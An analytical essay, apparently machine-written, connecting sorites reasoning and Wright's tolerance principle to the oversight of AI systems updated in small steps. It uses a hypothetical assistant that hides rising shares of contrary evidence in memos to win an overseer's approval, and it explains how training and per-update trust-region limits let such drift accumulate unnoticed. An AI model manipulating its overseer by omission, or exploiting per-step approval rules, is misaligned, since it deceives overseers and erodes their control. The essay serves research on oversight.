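# Tolerance principles, sorites reasoning and the stepwise drift of optimized AI behavior

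## Vague words, tolerance and the line between influence and manipulation

In the philosophy of language, the tolerance principle is the claim that if a vague word applies to one case, it applies to any case that differs only slightly from it. For example, a bald man who grows one more hair is still bald. Each such step seems plausible, but enough of them lead to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

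The same reasoning applies to the oversight of artificial intelligence. Developers change AI systems in many small steps, and each system has an overseer, the person or body that approves, rejects or corrects its actions or updates. The overseer must judge, among other things, whether the system is informing people or manipulating them, but "manipulation" is vague. If no tiny change ever turns acceptable influence into manipulation, many of them could seemingly take a system from acceptable influence to clear manipulation without any step the overseer could object to.

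### Borderline cases

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, uses baldness as an example. Picasso was clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, and some people fall in between, because neither the concept of baldness nor the habits of speakers set an exact number of hairs as the cutoff.

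Ignorance of the facts can produce a similar hesitation, but it is a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* describes a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not obese just by looking. His mother can weigh and measure him and calculate his body mass index, which may settle the matter. If it does, he was a borderline case only relative to judging by sight. An absolute borderline case is one that no method could settle. The usual example is a man 1.8 metres tall, because whether he counts as "tall" remains open even though everybody knows his height.

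A speaker can remove a word's ambiguity by saying what he means, but he can't remove its vagueness that way. "Child" can mean "offspring" or "young person", and a speaker who says which he had in mind is still using the word in its ordinary sense. If he defines "child" as "anyone under eighteen" for some purpose, as a statute does, he is giving the word a new, exact use.

Adding a "borderline" category between "bald" and "not bald" does not remove the vagueness, because there is no sharp line between the clear cases and the borderline ones. Twilight, for example, is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can say at what moment it begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and adding more categories does not solve it because each new category needs boundaries too.

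Not everyone accepts that higher-order vagueness exists. Diana Raffman has pointed out that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, though still meaningful. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that those who find the idea incoherent or illusory confuse it with a different kind of borderline borderline case, and that the apparent paradox disappears once the two are separated.

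### The sorites paradox and its four forms

Historians usually credit the paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either. The Sceptics later used such arguments against the Stoics' claims to knowledge. Dorothy Edgington has described two everyday versions: the unwelcome task that one can always put off until tomorrow without real harm, and the dieter for whom one more chocolate makes no difference.

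To build such an argument one needs a sorites series, a finite sequence of cases, each barely different from the last, that runs from a clear case of a word to a clear non-case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions:

1. The cases must lie in order along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as height does for "tall".
2. Neighboring cases must be indistinguishable or differ only slightly.
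3. The word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

Write $F$ for the word and $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$ for the cases. The *conditional* form then needs nothing beyond the rule that from "P" and "if P then Q" one may infer "Q":

- $F(a_1)$
- If $F(a_1)$, then $F(a_2)$
- If $F(a_2)$, then $F(a_3)$, and so on up to: if $F(a_{n-1})$, then $F(a_n)$
- Therefore $F(a_n)$

With a million grains, there are 999,999 of these "if" premises. Each looks true on its own, and the argument uses only elementary logic.

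The *inductive* form replaces the long list with one general premise: for every $n$, if $F(a_n)$ then $F(a_{n+1})$. Together with $F(a_1)$, this premise implies by mathematical induction that $F$ is true of every case in the series. This form makes the tolerance principle explicit, because the general premise is that principle applied to one series.

The obvious reply is to reject the general premise because its conclusion is false, but the *line-drawing* form of the argument shows that this implies a sharp line. Its premises are that $F$ is true of the first case and that $F$ is not true of every case, and nobody disputes either. By ordinary logic there must then be some $n$ for which $F(a_n)$ is true and $F(a_{n+1})$ is false, so that a single grain makes a heap or a single hair ends baldness. Vague words were supposed to lack such a line, so competent speakers seem committed both to drawing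 one somewhere in the series and to drawing it nowhere.

In the *forced march* form of the paradox (Åkerman credits the name to Terence Horgan, 1994), a questioner leads a competent speaker along the series and asks for a verdict on each case. She has to say that one grain is not a heap. She can then hardly say anything else about two grains, or about three, and she never gets a reason to change her answer from one case to the next. Of the four forms, this one is closest to the position of an overseer who receives the versions of a system one after another and must rule on each.

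All of these arguments also work in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is also a heap. So the flaw in the reasoning is not a bias towards leniency. A suspicious overseer could start from a clear case of manipulation and use the same reasoning to condemn perfectly honest advice.

### Wright's notion of tolerance

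The term "tolerance" comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (Wright, 1975) discusses words that stop applying after a large enough change in some respect, such as number of grains for "heap", shade for "red" or degree of maturity for "child". A word is tolerant in that respect if there is also some amount of change, greater than zero, that is never enough to affect whether the word applies. The same small amount must be harmless at every point in the series, which allows the steps to be chained together.

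Wright considers an objection to his own account. If two neighboring countries have never agreed on where their border lies, it doesn't follow that a traveller walking towards the second can always take one more step and still be in the first. Perhaps English speakers have likewise settled that "heap" has a boundary, but not where it is. On this view, the word is vague because speakers haven't finished defining it, and that doesn't entitle them to keep applying it each time a grain is removed.

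Wright answers that a sharp boundary would defeat the purpose of many words. People apply "heap" after a casual look, so a difference they can't see that way should not affect whether the word applies. They learn "red" from samples and apply it from memory, so neither should a difference too slight to remember. His most instructive example here is "child". Whether someone is an infant, a child or an adult affects a lot, including which duties others may expect of them, and Wright thinks it irrational and unfair to base such large distinctions on a difference of one heartbeat. Where the law has to do so, as with the voting age, he says it is done "with a sense of artificiality and absurdity".

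"Manipulation" is like "child" in this respect. Calling an influence manipulative usually criticizes the person behind it, and many people hold that consent obtained by manipulation does not count. If it is unfair for a trivial difference to have such serious consequences, Wright's reasoning suggests that "manipulation" is tolerant too.

Wright took the contradiction as evidence against the view that speakers follow rules they could discover by reflecting on their own practice, because no one could follow the rules that such reflection turns up without contradicting themselves. He did not conclude that a single grain can be a heap. Others have drawn different lessons, and the tolerance principle has more than one reading.

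### What counts as manipulation

All this matters more because philosophers have no exact definition of manipulation. Most agree that it differs from rational persuasion on one side and coercion on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposed accounts into three families.

One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, because the message would change what someone does without entering her deliberation. This strict account leaves out most of what people call manipulation, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. A weaker version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and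 could not easily become aware of. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, so this version has difficulty counting them as manipulation. "Easily" is also a matter of degree. A fact in a footnote is easier to find than one in an appendix, which is easier to find than one in a file that the reader has to request.

On the trickery account, the manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state. This may be a false belief, as with a lie, but it may also be misplaced guilt or undue attention to a minor point. On Robert Noggle's 1996 version, there are norms or ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and manipulation is the attempt to make a person's states fall short of them. The account fits Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. It fits emotional blackmail less well, because the target may see her situation accurately. Defenders of the account also disagree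 about whether the state has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. On either view, the fault can vary in degree. For example, confidence in a plan can exceed what the evidence supports by a little or a lot.

The pressure account starts from cases that the trickery account has difficulty explaining. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it plain that she will be upset if he refuses. He is not convinced that he should take it, and he could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. On this account, manipulation falls in the middle of a scale that runs from persuasion without pressure to coercion. Most proponents claim only that this kind of pressure is enough for manipulation, not that all manipulation involves it. The theory itself makes manipulation a matter of degree, since no point on the scale marks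 where persuasion stops.

Some writers define manipulation in deliberately vague terms. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and says that the openness of that word is appropriate. He treats a road sign about deer as clearly not manipulative and a vivid presentation of the merits of a particular mortgage as a borderline case. He describes honest persuasion just as loosely, as facts and reasons presented in a sufficiently fair and neutral way.

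Others doubt that any definition of manipulation is adequate. Felicia Ackerman (1995) argued that "manipulation" is tied to a list of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops a similar view, in which influences range from clear cases to clear non-cases with no clear boundary between them. If they are right, the word is vague both in how many of the features an influence must have and in how much of each.

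### An assistant that writes memos

A sorites series changes along a single dimension, so a usable example has to hold most of those features fixed and vary one. One example is an AI assistant that proposes plans to an overseer and writes a memo supporting each one. No plan goes ahead without the overseer's approval.

The example uses three technical terms. An AI system of this sort is a program whose behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers set during training. In one common kind of *training update*, the system produces some outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an automatic calculation shifts the numbers slightly to make outputs like the better-rated ones more likely. The *policy* is the rule by which the system, with its current numbers, chooses what to output. Nobody writes this rule down, and developers learn about it largely by watching what the system does. A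 *checkpoint* is a copy of the system saved at one moment, so each checkpoint has its own policy.

We can number the assistant's possible policies from 0 to 100, where they differ only in the percentage of the known contrary evidence that the memo leaves out to win approval. If the assistant knows of 200 facts of about equal weight against a plan, policy 0 reports all of them, policy 10 omits 20, policy 11 omits 22, and policy 100 sends the overseer a memo that mentions nothing against the plan. Every memo is otherwise accurate, and none of them threatens or flatters.

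Suppose policies up to about 30 are clearly acceptable, those from about 70 up are clearly manipulative, and those in between are borderline. The series then meets the three conditions: the policies are in order, neighbors differ by one percentage point, and "acceptable influence" is true of policy 0 and false of policy 100. The borderline policies are borderline in the absolute sense. An auditor with a complete list of what the memo under policy 50 left out would know everything relevant about that memo and still be unable to determine whether it is manipulative.

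The boundaries at 30 and 70 are themselves vague, which is why both figures come with "about". Neither policy 29 nor policy 31 is the point where the clear cases end. This is higher-order vagueness again. An overseer who planned to act at the first borderline policy would have as much trouble finding it as finding the first manipulative one.

The example fits two of the three accounts better than it fits the pressure account. The overseer cannot easily notice what is missing, and she ends up more confident in the plan than the evidence warrants, but nobody pressures her. One could easily construct a series for the pressure account by varying how many reminders each policy has the assistant send before she has had time to reply.

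Some readers will think that leaving out even one fact to win approval is manipulative. That position is coherent, and it draws a sharp line between policy 0 and policy 1. The stipulation sets it aside because honest persuasion, as Sunstein describes it, has to be sufficiently fair but need not be complete. Readers who still disagree can instead consider a series of policies that differ in how prominently the memo displays the favorable facts. Every memo has to put something first, so that series has no obviously innocent starting point.

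## What the tolerance principle claims about a series of AI policies

In the memo example, each policy from 0 to 100 omits two more of the 200 facts against a plan than the one before it. Write $A(k)$ for "policy $k$ is acceptable influence". The sorites argument is then:

- $A(0)$
- If $A(0)$, then $A(1)$
- If $A(1)$, then $A(2)$, and so on up to: if $A(99)$, then $A(100)$
- Therefore $A(100)$

The same case supports each of the 100 "if" premises. For example, a memo under policy 41 leaves out 82 facts and a memo under policy 42 leaves out 84, and it is hard to believe that the first memo is fair and the second manipulative. Yet the premises together imply that an assistant may hide every known objection to a plan to get it approved.

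Like the argument about heaps, this one works in reverse. Here $M(k)$ means that policy $k$ is manipulative. If putting two facts back into a memo never turns manipulation into honest persuasion, then $M(100)$ implies $M(99)$, $M(98)$ and so on down to $M(0)$.

The reversed argument uses the same 100 "if" premises as the original and differs only in where it starts. Acceptable influence is defined as influence that is not manipulation, so in ordinary logic "if $A(41)$, then $A(42)$" is equivalent to "if $M(42)$, then $M(41)$". Anyone who accepts all the premises and both clear cases has to conclude that every policy in the series is both acceptable and manipulative.

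One response is to keep the premises and give up a clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this move to Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler (both 1979), who held that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. Here, that would mean saying that nothing is ever manipulation, which would leave the overseer with nothing to look for. Most people would rather give up a premise. If there is a single line in the series, then exactly one of the 100 premises is false, so it is unsurprising that each looks plausible on its own.

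### What counts as a small step

The steps of a sorites series have to be small on the dimension that decides whether the word applies. Two men who differ by a centimetre in height may have very different amounts of hair, so if one is bald, their similar height is no reason to call the other bald. For manipulation, the relevant differences are in the features that make influence manipulative, such as how much a memo hides or how much pressure it puts on the reader, but developers often measure other things.

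One of these is the change in a system's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the assistant drafts two memos, one complete and one that omits every objection, scores both, and sends whichever scores higher. The complete memo scores 0.501 and the one-sided memo 0.499. If a training update lowers the complete memo's score by 0.002 and raises the other's by the same amount, the assistant will send the one-sided memo, as policy 100 would, even though the update may have hardly changed the weights. Experiments on real language models have also found large changes in behavior after small changes in training.

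Averages can also mislead. Policy 1 omits two facts from every memo, so its average omission rate is 1 percent. Another policy could have the same average if it sent 990 complete memos out of every 1,000 and left all the contrary evidence out of the other ten. Those ten would be clearly manipulative, and they could be the memos about the riskiest plans.

Even the number of omitted facts is a good measure of fairness only because the example assumes that the facts matter about equally. If one of the 200 facts is that the plan is illegal, leaving it out raises the omission rate by only half a percentage point but makes the memo far less fair. Conversely, an update that made the assistant write in French would change every word of its memos without necessarily making them less fair.

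A developer who reports that an update changed the weights by a tenth of a percent has not yet supplied a premise of the sorites argument. He also has to show that the update barely changed what is hidden in the memos and how they are used to press the overseer. Even then, it matters what he takes tolerance to imply about the update.

### Truth, evidence and decisions

Someone who says that a tiny change never makes the difference between acceptable influence and manipulation could mean any of three things:

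- The *truth reading* is a claim about the policies. If policy $k$ is acceptable, so is policy $k+1$, which means that no small step crosses the line.
- The *evidence reading* is a claim about overseers. No overseer can tell, of any particular small step, that it crossed the line.
- The *decision rule* is an instruction to overseers. Never block an update because of a tiny difference from the version you have already approved.

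The truth reading contradicts the clear cases, but the evidence reading does not. Suppose there is a sharp line between policies 52 and 53 that nobody could ever discover. Epistemicist philosophers believe that all vague words have such hidden boundaries. The truth reading is then false, because policy 52 is acceptable and policy 53 is not. The evidence reading is still true, because an overseer who compares the two memos finds 104 omissions in one and 106 in the other, and has no reason to draw the line there.

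An overseer who knows that policy 0 is acceptable and policy 100 is manipulative knows that acceptable influence ended somewhere between them, even if she can't say at which step. Similarly, someone may know that one of a hundred sealed envelopes contains a cheque without knowing which one.

The evidence reading doesn't depend on a hidden line either, because if there is no fact about where acceptable influence ends, the overseer has no crossing to detect at any step. So people who think vagueness is a matter of ignorance and people who think it is a matter of meaning can both accept this reading. In *El principio de tolerancia en clave híbrida*, Borzi (2026) combines the two approaches into a hybrid reading of tolerance because she thinks each is limited on its own.

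The overseer may also be able to make the more modest judgment that a step leaves the assistant's influence acceptable but no longer definitely acceptable. *Eliminability of HOV*, a paper on higher-order vagueness, points out that a difference too small to affect whether a word applies may still affect whether it *definitely* applies. The step from policy 30 to policy 31 might make such a difference, and an overseer could reasonably care about it.

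The decision rule, unlike the two claims, is neither true nor false; overseers either follow it or don't. An overseer who approves policy 0 and then follows the rule through 100 updates will have approved policy 100. She will end up with the one-sided memos even if she doesn't believe the truth reading, and even if she is certain that the updates will cross a sharp line at some point.

Drift can occur even if nobody holds an opinion about manipulation. A release script that passes every update whose omission rate is within one percentage point of the previous version's would allow the same *cumulative drift*, the total change in behavior since the first version. Refuting the truth reading therefore does not prevent drift, which requires only the decision rule.

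An overseer might adopt such a rule because she can't show that a given update made the assistant manipulative and concludes that she has no grounds for blocking it. Her conclusion requires both the evidence reading and the premise that she may block an update only if she can show that that particular update crossed the line. This premise puts the burden of proof on whoever objects. If the developer instead had to show that each new version was still acceptable, the same ignorance would be a reason to withhold approval, and the updates would stop before policy 100.

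An overseer can also withhold approval without claiming that the new version is manipulative. Carter's *Keeping Vague Score* treats accepting and rejecting a description as separate acts. On his account, someone who has called policy 40 acceptable is not permitted to call policy 41 unacceptable, but she may decline to classify it. The overseer could therefore keep the assistant at policy 40 without claiming a moral difference between the two.

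An update, however, either goes ahead or it doesn't. Wright makes a similar point about language, where speakers can be more or less justified in applying a word but can only apply it or withhold it. If an overseer declines to give a verdict, an update that needs her approval is blocked, while one that goes ahead unless she objects is let through.

### Which of Wright's reasons apply to manipulation

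Not all of Wright's reasons for thinking vague words tolerant apply to "manipulation". His arguments about "heap" and "red" start from the limits of what people notice and remember. An overseer who skims a memo won't notice that two more facts are missing, but the developers can count them. Wright imagines people with such poor memories for shades that they need a colour chart to tell yellow from orange. With the chart, they can draw distinctions too fine for anyone to remember. Counting omissions similarly lets a team draw fine distinctions, although the count does not show where manipulation begins.

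Wright finds a deeper source of tolerance in the fact that colour words depend only on how things look. If two patches look exactly alike, "red" applies to both or to neither. But a row of patches can run from red to orange with each looking exactly like the next, because differences too small to see add up to a visible one. A word that depends only on looks must therefore be tolerant along the whole row.

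Whether a memo is manipulative depends on more than how it reads. Two memos can seem equally fair to the overseer even though one conceals far more than the other, and on the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the influence she can't see is what matters. So she isn't entitled to treat two versions alike just because she can't tell them apart by reading their memos.

Wright's point about explanation applies better to AI policies. He argues that becoming an adolescent can explain a change in someone's behavior only if adolescents differ substantially from children. Suppose an overseer has begun approving bad plans, and the only change in the assistant is that its memos omit two more facts out of 200. "The assistant has started to manipulate her" would similarly be a poor explanation of her approvals.

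His moral argument, that a trivial difference cannot justify very different treatment, applies at least in part to a series of AI policies. It is persuasive about blame, since it would be odd to denounce the developer of policy 53 as a manipulator while praising the developer of policy 52 for honesty.

But the idea leads to absurd results when applied to a prohibition. Suppose a developer forbids the assistant to manipulate its overseer. Policy 0 complies, so he allows it. If a trivial difference can't justify different treatment, he must also allow policy 1, then policy 2, and eventually policy 100, so his prohibition forbids nothing. If he starts from policy 100, which plainly violates the prohibition, he ends up forbidding policy 0 as well, and the assistant isn't allowed to give even honest advice. The same reasoning would undermine every prohibition on something that comes in degrees.

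Suppose the developer sets an exact limit and forbids any memo that omits more than 40 percent of the known contrary evidence. Policy 40 is then allowed and policy 41 is forbidden, although the two extra facts that policy 41 omits don't justify the different treatment. The different treatment is justified because some limit is needed to exclude policy 100, and any limit has to fall between two neighboring policies. A voting age can be defended in the same way. People's judgment doesn't suddenly improve on a birthday, but without some age limit toddlers could vote.

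Fairness is also less of a concern with AI updates than with people. A teenager who misses the voting age by one day loses the chance to vote in that election. When an overseer blocks a small update, the developer loses whatever small improvement it contained, and the overseer doesn't have to accuse the developer of manipulation.

### A paradox about what one ought to do

If a decision rule alone can cause drift, the form of tolerance that matters most to an overseer is about what she ought to do. Ivan Hu's *Defeasible Tolerance and the Sorites* (2020) takes a similar approach to vague words in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as treating the sorites as a type of *deontic* paradox, one about obligation and permission. On such an approach, tolerance governs how people should use a word, so someone who calls one man bald should not treat a nearly identical man differently.

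Hu treats reasoning from this norm as *defeasible*: a conclusion holds by default, but new information can undermine it. For example, someone who knows that the library opens on weekdays may conclude that it will be open on Monday. If she learns that Monday is a public holiday, she drops that conclusion but can keep her general belief about weekdays. Hu uses a *nonmonotonic* logic, which differs from standard logic in that a conclusion may no longer follow once premises are added.

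This lets him keep tolerance without accepting the contradiction. An overseer could likewise treat "approve an update that differs trivially from an approved version" as a default. Knowing that policy 100 is manipulative would then give her a reason not to follow the default to the end of the series. But that knowledge does not identify which update to reject, so she would still need a stopping rule.

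Hu also distinguishes two types of tolerance, based on different deontic notions. The contrast between "ought" and "may" illustrates why the choice of notion matters. If an overseer who has approved policy 40 *may* approve policy 41, she can stop at 40 without breaking any rule, but if she *ought* to approve it, she needs a reason to stop.

Tolerance of this kind is compatible with the view that vagueness is ignorance. Hu's doctoral dissertation, *Epistemicism* (2015), defends a version of that view that allows for tolerance. *Tolerant Reasoning* (2021) discusses a similar conception of tolerance as a soft rule that people can use in ordinary reasoning if they take care to avoid paradoxes.

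Wright suggested something like this care in 1975, when he compared speakers to citizens under a tax system that works partly because it has loopholes and people refrain from exploiting them. Speakers rely on tolerance for a step or two but don't apply it all the way through the series. An overseer who has committed to approving every small update has given up that restraint.

### Theories of vagueness in AI governance

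Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, directly connect theories of vagueness with the governance of AI. They argue that people who propose ways to make AI safe often assume one of three such theories without examining it, and that each theory goes with its own standard for judging systems and its own kind of human feedback.

| Theory of vagueness | Standard | Feedback |
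|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: a sharp boundary exists, though people may not know where it is | Metanormativism: one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, even if people lack the information to tell | Preference learning: infer what people want from how they behave |
| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favors one boundary over another | Value pluralism: no single scheme can capture all human values | Refusal: reject a system as unsuitable |
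| Semantic indeterminism: a word's boundaries depend on what a community agrees | Fuzziness: different communities draw different lines | Equitable outcomes: find and reduce bias between groups |

In the memo example, a developer who relied on preference learning would study which memos the overseer approves and train the assistant to write more like them. Dobbe and colleagues consider this approach inadequate when people's behavior is hard to observe, including when concerns about surveillance or manipulation are the obstacle. The example adds another difficulty, because if the overseer approved a plan because the memo hid the objections, her approval is poor evidence of what she would have wanted had she known about them.

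Refusal would let an overseer reject the assistant altogether, but Dobbe and colleagues leave open whether refusal alone can lead to anything better. They want developers to combine several kinds of feedback and make room for *dissent*, meaning objections to the basis on which people agreed to a system's design. Through dissent, an overseer who can't find fault with any single update can still object to the standard for approving updates.

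Dobbe and colleagues say little more about stepwise drift. They call a situation vague when people have no shared categories for deciding whether a system is safe, which is a much broader sense of vagueness than a word having borderline cases. They use the example of the heap to illustrate the three theories but do not consider a series of updates.

The theories are also only loosely connected to the kinds of feedback. Dobbe and colleagues describe epistemicism as implying that more information may help to reveal the boundary, which makes preference learning seem like a natural next step. But many epistemicists think no amount of information would reveal it. And someone who believes in hidden boundaries can still support people's right to refuse a system.

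Their central notion, "hard choices", raises a further problem. They take the term from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for choices between options that differ greatly in kind, where neither is better but it may matter very much which one a person picks. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang argues that such cases are not cases of vagueness. She says that an arbitrary stipulation is enough to resolve vagueness but leaves something unresolved in a hard case.

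A limit of 40 percent on omissions would be a stipulation of that kind. It would settle which memos the developer allows, even though 39 or 41 percent would have done as well. But suppose the developer has to choose between an assistant whose memos are complete but too long for most overseers to follow and one whose memos are clear but leave things out. An arbitrary choice would not show that he had given completeness and clarity their proper weight. Dobbe and colleagues are more useful for decisions like this one than for a long series of tiny steps.

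## How optimization makes small steps add up in one direction

An overseer who approves every small update makes drift possible, but that doesn't explain why the updates would all go in the same direction. Someone who idly adds and removes grains of sand may leave a heap about as big as he found it. But training produces variations in a system's behavior and keeps the ones that raise a score, so the steps tend to go in whatever direction the score rewards.

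Suppose the memo-writing assistant's score is the percentage of its plans that the overseer approves. Under policy 0, she sees every fact against each plan and approves 60 percent of the plans. Each later policy leaves out two more facts than the one before, which raises her approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. Each policy therefore scores higher than the one before, up to policy 100, under which she approves 80 percent. The score rises at the same rate around policy 30, where the borderline cases begin, and around policy 70, where they end.

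Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned manipulative tactics, even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) discusses evidence that some kinds of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, grow stronger after training on human preferences. It is often unclear whether the learned score, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

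### Directed and random steps

If a quantity starts at 0 and takes 100 steps of 0.01, all upward, it ends at 1. If a coin toss determines the direction of each step, most of the steps cancel, and the quantity typically ends about 0.1 from where it started. This is because each step adds $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ to the variance of the total, so 100 steps add 0.01, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. In general, $n$ steps of size $s$ cover a distance of $ns$ if they all go in the same direction, and typically about $s\sqrt{n}$ if their directions are random.

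Real training lies between these extremes, since every update depends on a limited and noisy sample of outputs. But even a slight bias produces a clear trend if the process runs long enough. Suppose each step of 0.01 has a 55 percent chance of going up and a 45 percent chance of going down. After 100 steps, the expected gain is 0.1 and the random spread is also about 0.1, so an observer could easily miss the trend. After 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 1 and the spread is only about 0.3.

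Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found this kind of accumulation in real training runs. They studied training in which a rule checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a math problem. They fitted a straight line to the path of each weight across the checkpoints of one run. For over 70 percent of the weights, the line accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation. The probabilities the model gave to words in a fixed set of texts also changed steadily on a logarithmic scale, and the pattern recurred across 13 combinations of models, data and algorithms.

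The proposed explanation is that a single update assigns credit very inaccurately. A good step of reasoning loses credit if the final answer is wrong, and a bad step gains credit if the answer is right. Over many updates these errors largely cancel, leaving a fairly constant push towards whatever successful answers have in common. The runs rewarded correct answers rather than approval, so they are evidence that noisy updates can add up, but not that they add up to manipulation.

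### Limits on the size of an update

Developers often limit how far one update may change a policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced a well-known method of this kind, TRPO. As in other training updates, the assistant would write a batch of memos, and the algorithm would shift the weights to make the better-rated ones more likely. TRPO limits how much the new policy may differ from the old one. The new policy then becomes the current one, and the process repeats.

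The limit exists because the ratings are of memos the old policy wrote, so they are a poor guide to a policy that writes very different ones. The permitted region around the old policy is called the "trust region". It moves with the policy after each update, so nothing in the procedure limits the distance from the first policy. Schulman and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of their method never lowers the expected score from one update to the next. If the score is approval, the idealized method never lowers expected approval, however the assistant obtains it.

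TRPO measures the difference between policies by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that two policies give to an output $y$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

This is zero if the policies are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outputs that $Q$ makes unlikely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

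Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The total variation distance between two policies runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If the distance is 0.01, their chances of producing a manipulative memo differ by at most one percentage point, however one defines "manipulative".

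*Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}.$$

A limit of 0.0002 nats per update therefore allows a total variation of at most $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$. Total variation also obeys the *triangle inequality*, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour. For a series of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$, this means that

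$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_0, \pi_n) \le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_0, \pi_1) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_1, \pi_2) + \cdots + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_{n-1}, \pi_n).$$

After 100 updates, the bound can be as large as $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. This is the greatest possible distance between two policies, so the bound no longer rules out a complete change of behavior.

This is an upper bound, not a prediction. If the 100 updates went in random directions, the total would typically be closer to 0.1. Even if they all went in the same direction, the total would fall a little short of the bound. If an assistant chose only between a complete memo and a one-sided one, raising the share of one-sided memos from 1 percent to 99 percent would take about 140 updates of the largest permitted size.

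Adding up the KL divergences of successive updates doesn't bound the total change, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For small changes it grows with the square of the change, so 100 equal updates of 0.0002 nats in one direction produce a divergence of roughly $100^2 \times 0.0002 = 2$ nats from the original policy. Adding the divergences gives only 0.02 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality would imply a total variation of at most 0.1. That sum is about right only for steps in random directions.

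*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the score rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. One would expect this if each small change in the policy adds about the same amount to the score.

### What a limit per update can miss

TRPO limits the average divergence over situations, because enforcing a limit in every situation would be impractical. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that Pinsker's inequality then bounds only the average total variation. If 999 situations out of 1,000 stayed the same, an update could use its whole allowance on the remaining one, which could diverge by up to 0.2 nats, permitting a total variation of up to 0.32 in a single step.

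The effect of a limit also depends on whether it covers whole responses or single *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) states that the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities for a response is the sum of the corresponding logarithms for its tokens. Small differences therefore add up within a single memo. With a limit of 0.0002 nats per token, a memo of 500 tokens could change by 0.1 nats in one update, which allows a total variation of up to 0.22. The bound would then become useless after five such updates rather than 100.

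The most common algorithm for training language models in this way, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), doesn't enforce a KL limit. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm removes the incentive to push it further. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) points out that this "clipping" neither strictly bounds the ratio nor guarantees any limit on the divergence.

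Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a drop of 19 percentage points, the ratio is about 0.81 and PPO may not clip the change. If another token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, an increase of less than one percentage point, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it. So the figure of 0.01 per update doesn't apply to PPO.

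Qi and colleagues propose limiting an estimate of the divergence directly. In their experiments, training without such a limit eventually collapsed, even when the updates to the weights were very small. It also collapsed when they measured the limit from a recomputed, slightly different copy of the policy that had produced the data. Trust regions thus have to move with the policy to keep each update reliable, so limiting cumulative drift requires something else.

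### Search that keeps whatever scores higher

Developers can also improve a system in small steps by editing its prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with each task. This doesn't require gradients or changes to the weights. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes two methods that automate the editing.

One method, SkillOpt, edits a document of instructions for a model. The model attempts a batch of tasks, and a second model studies the successes and failures and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements. The method tests the edited document on separate tasks and accepts it only if it scores strictly higher than the best version so far. It stores rejected edits to discourage the second model from proposing them again.

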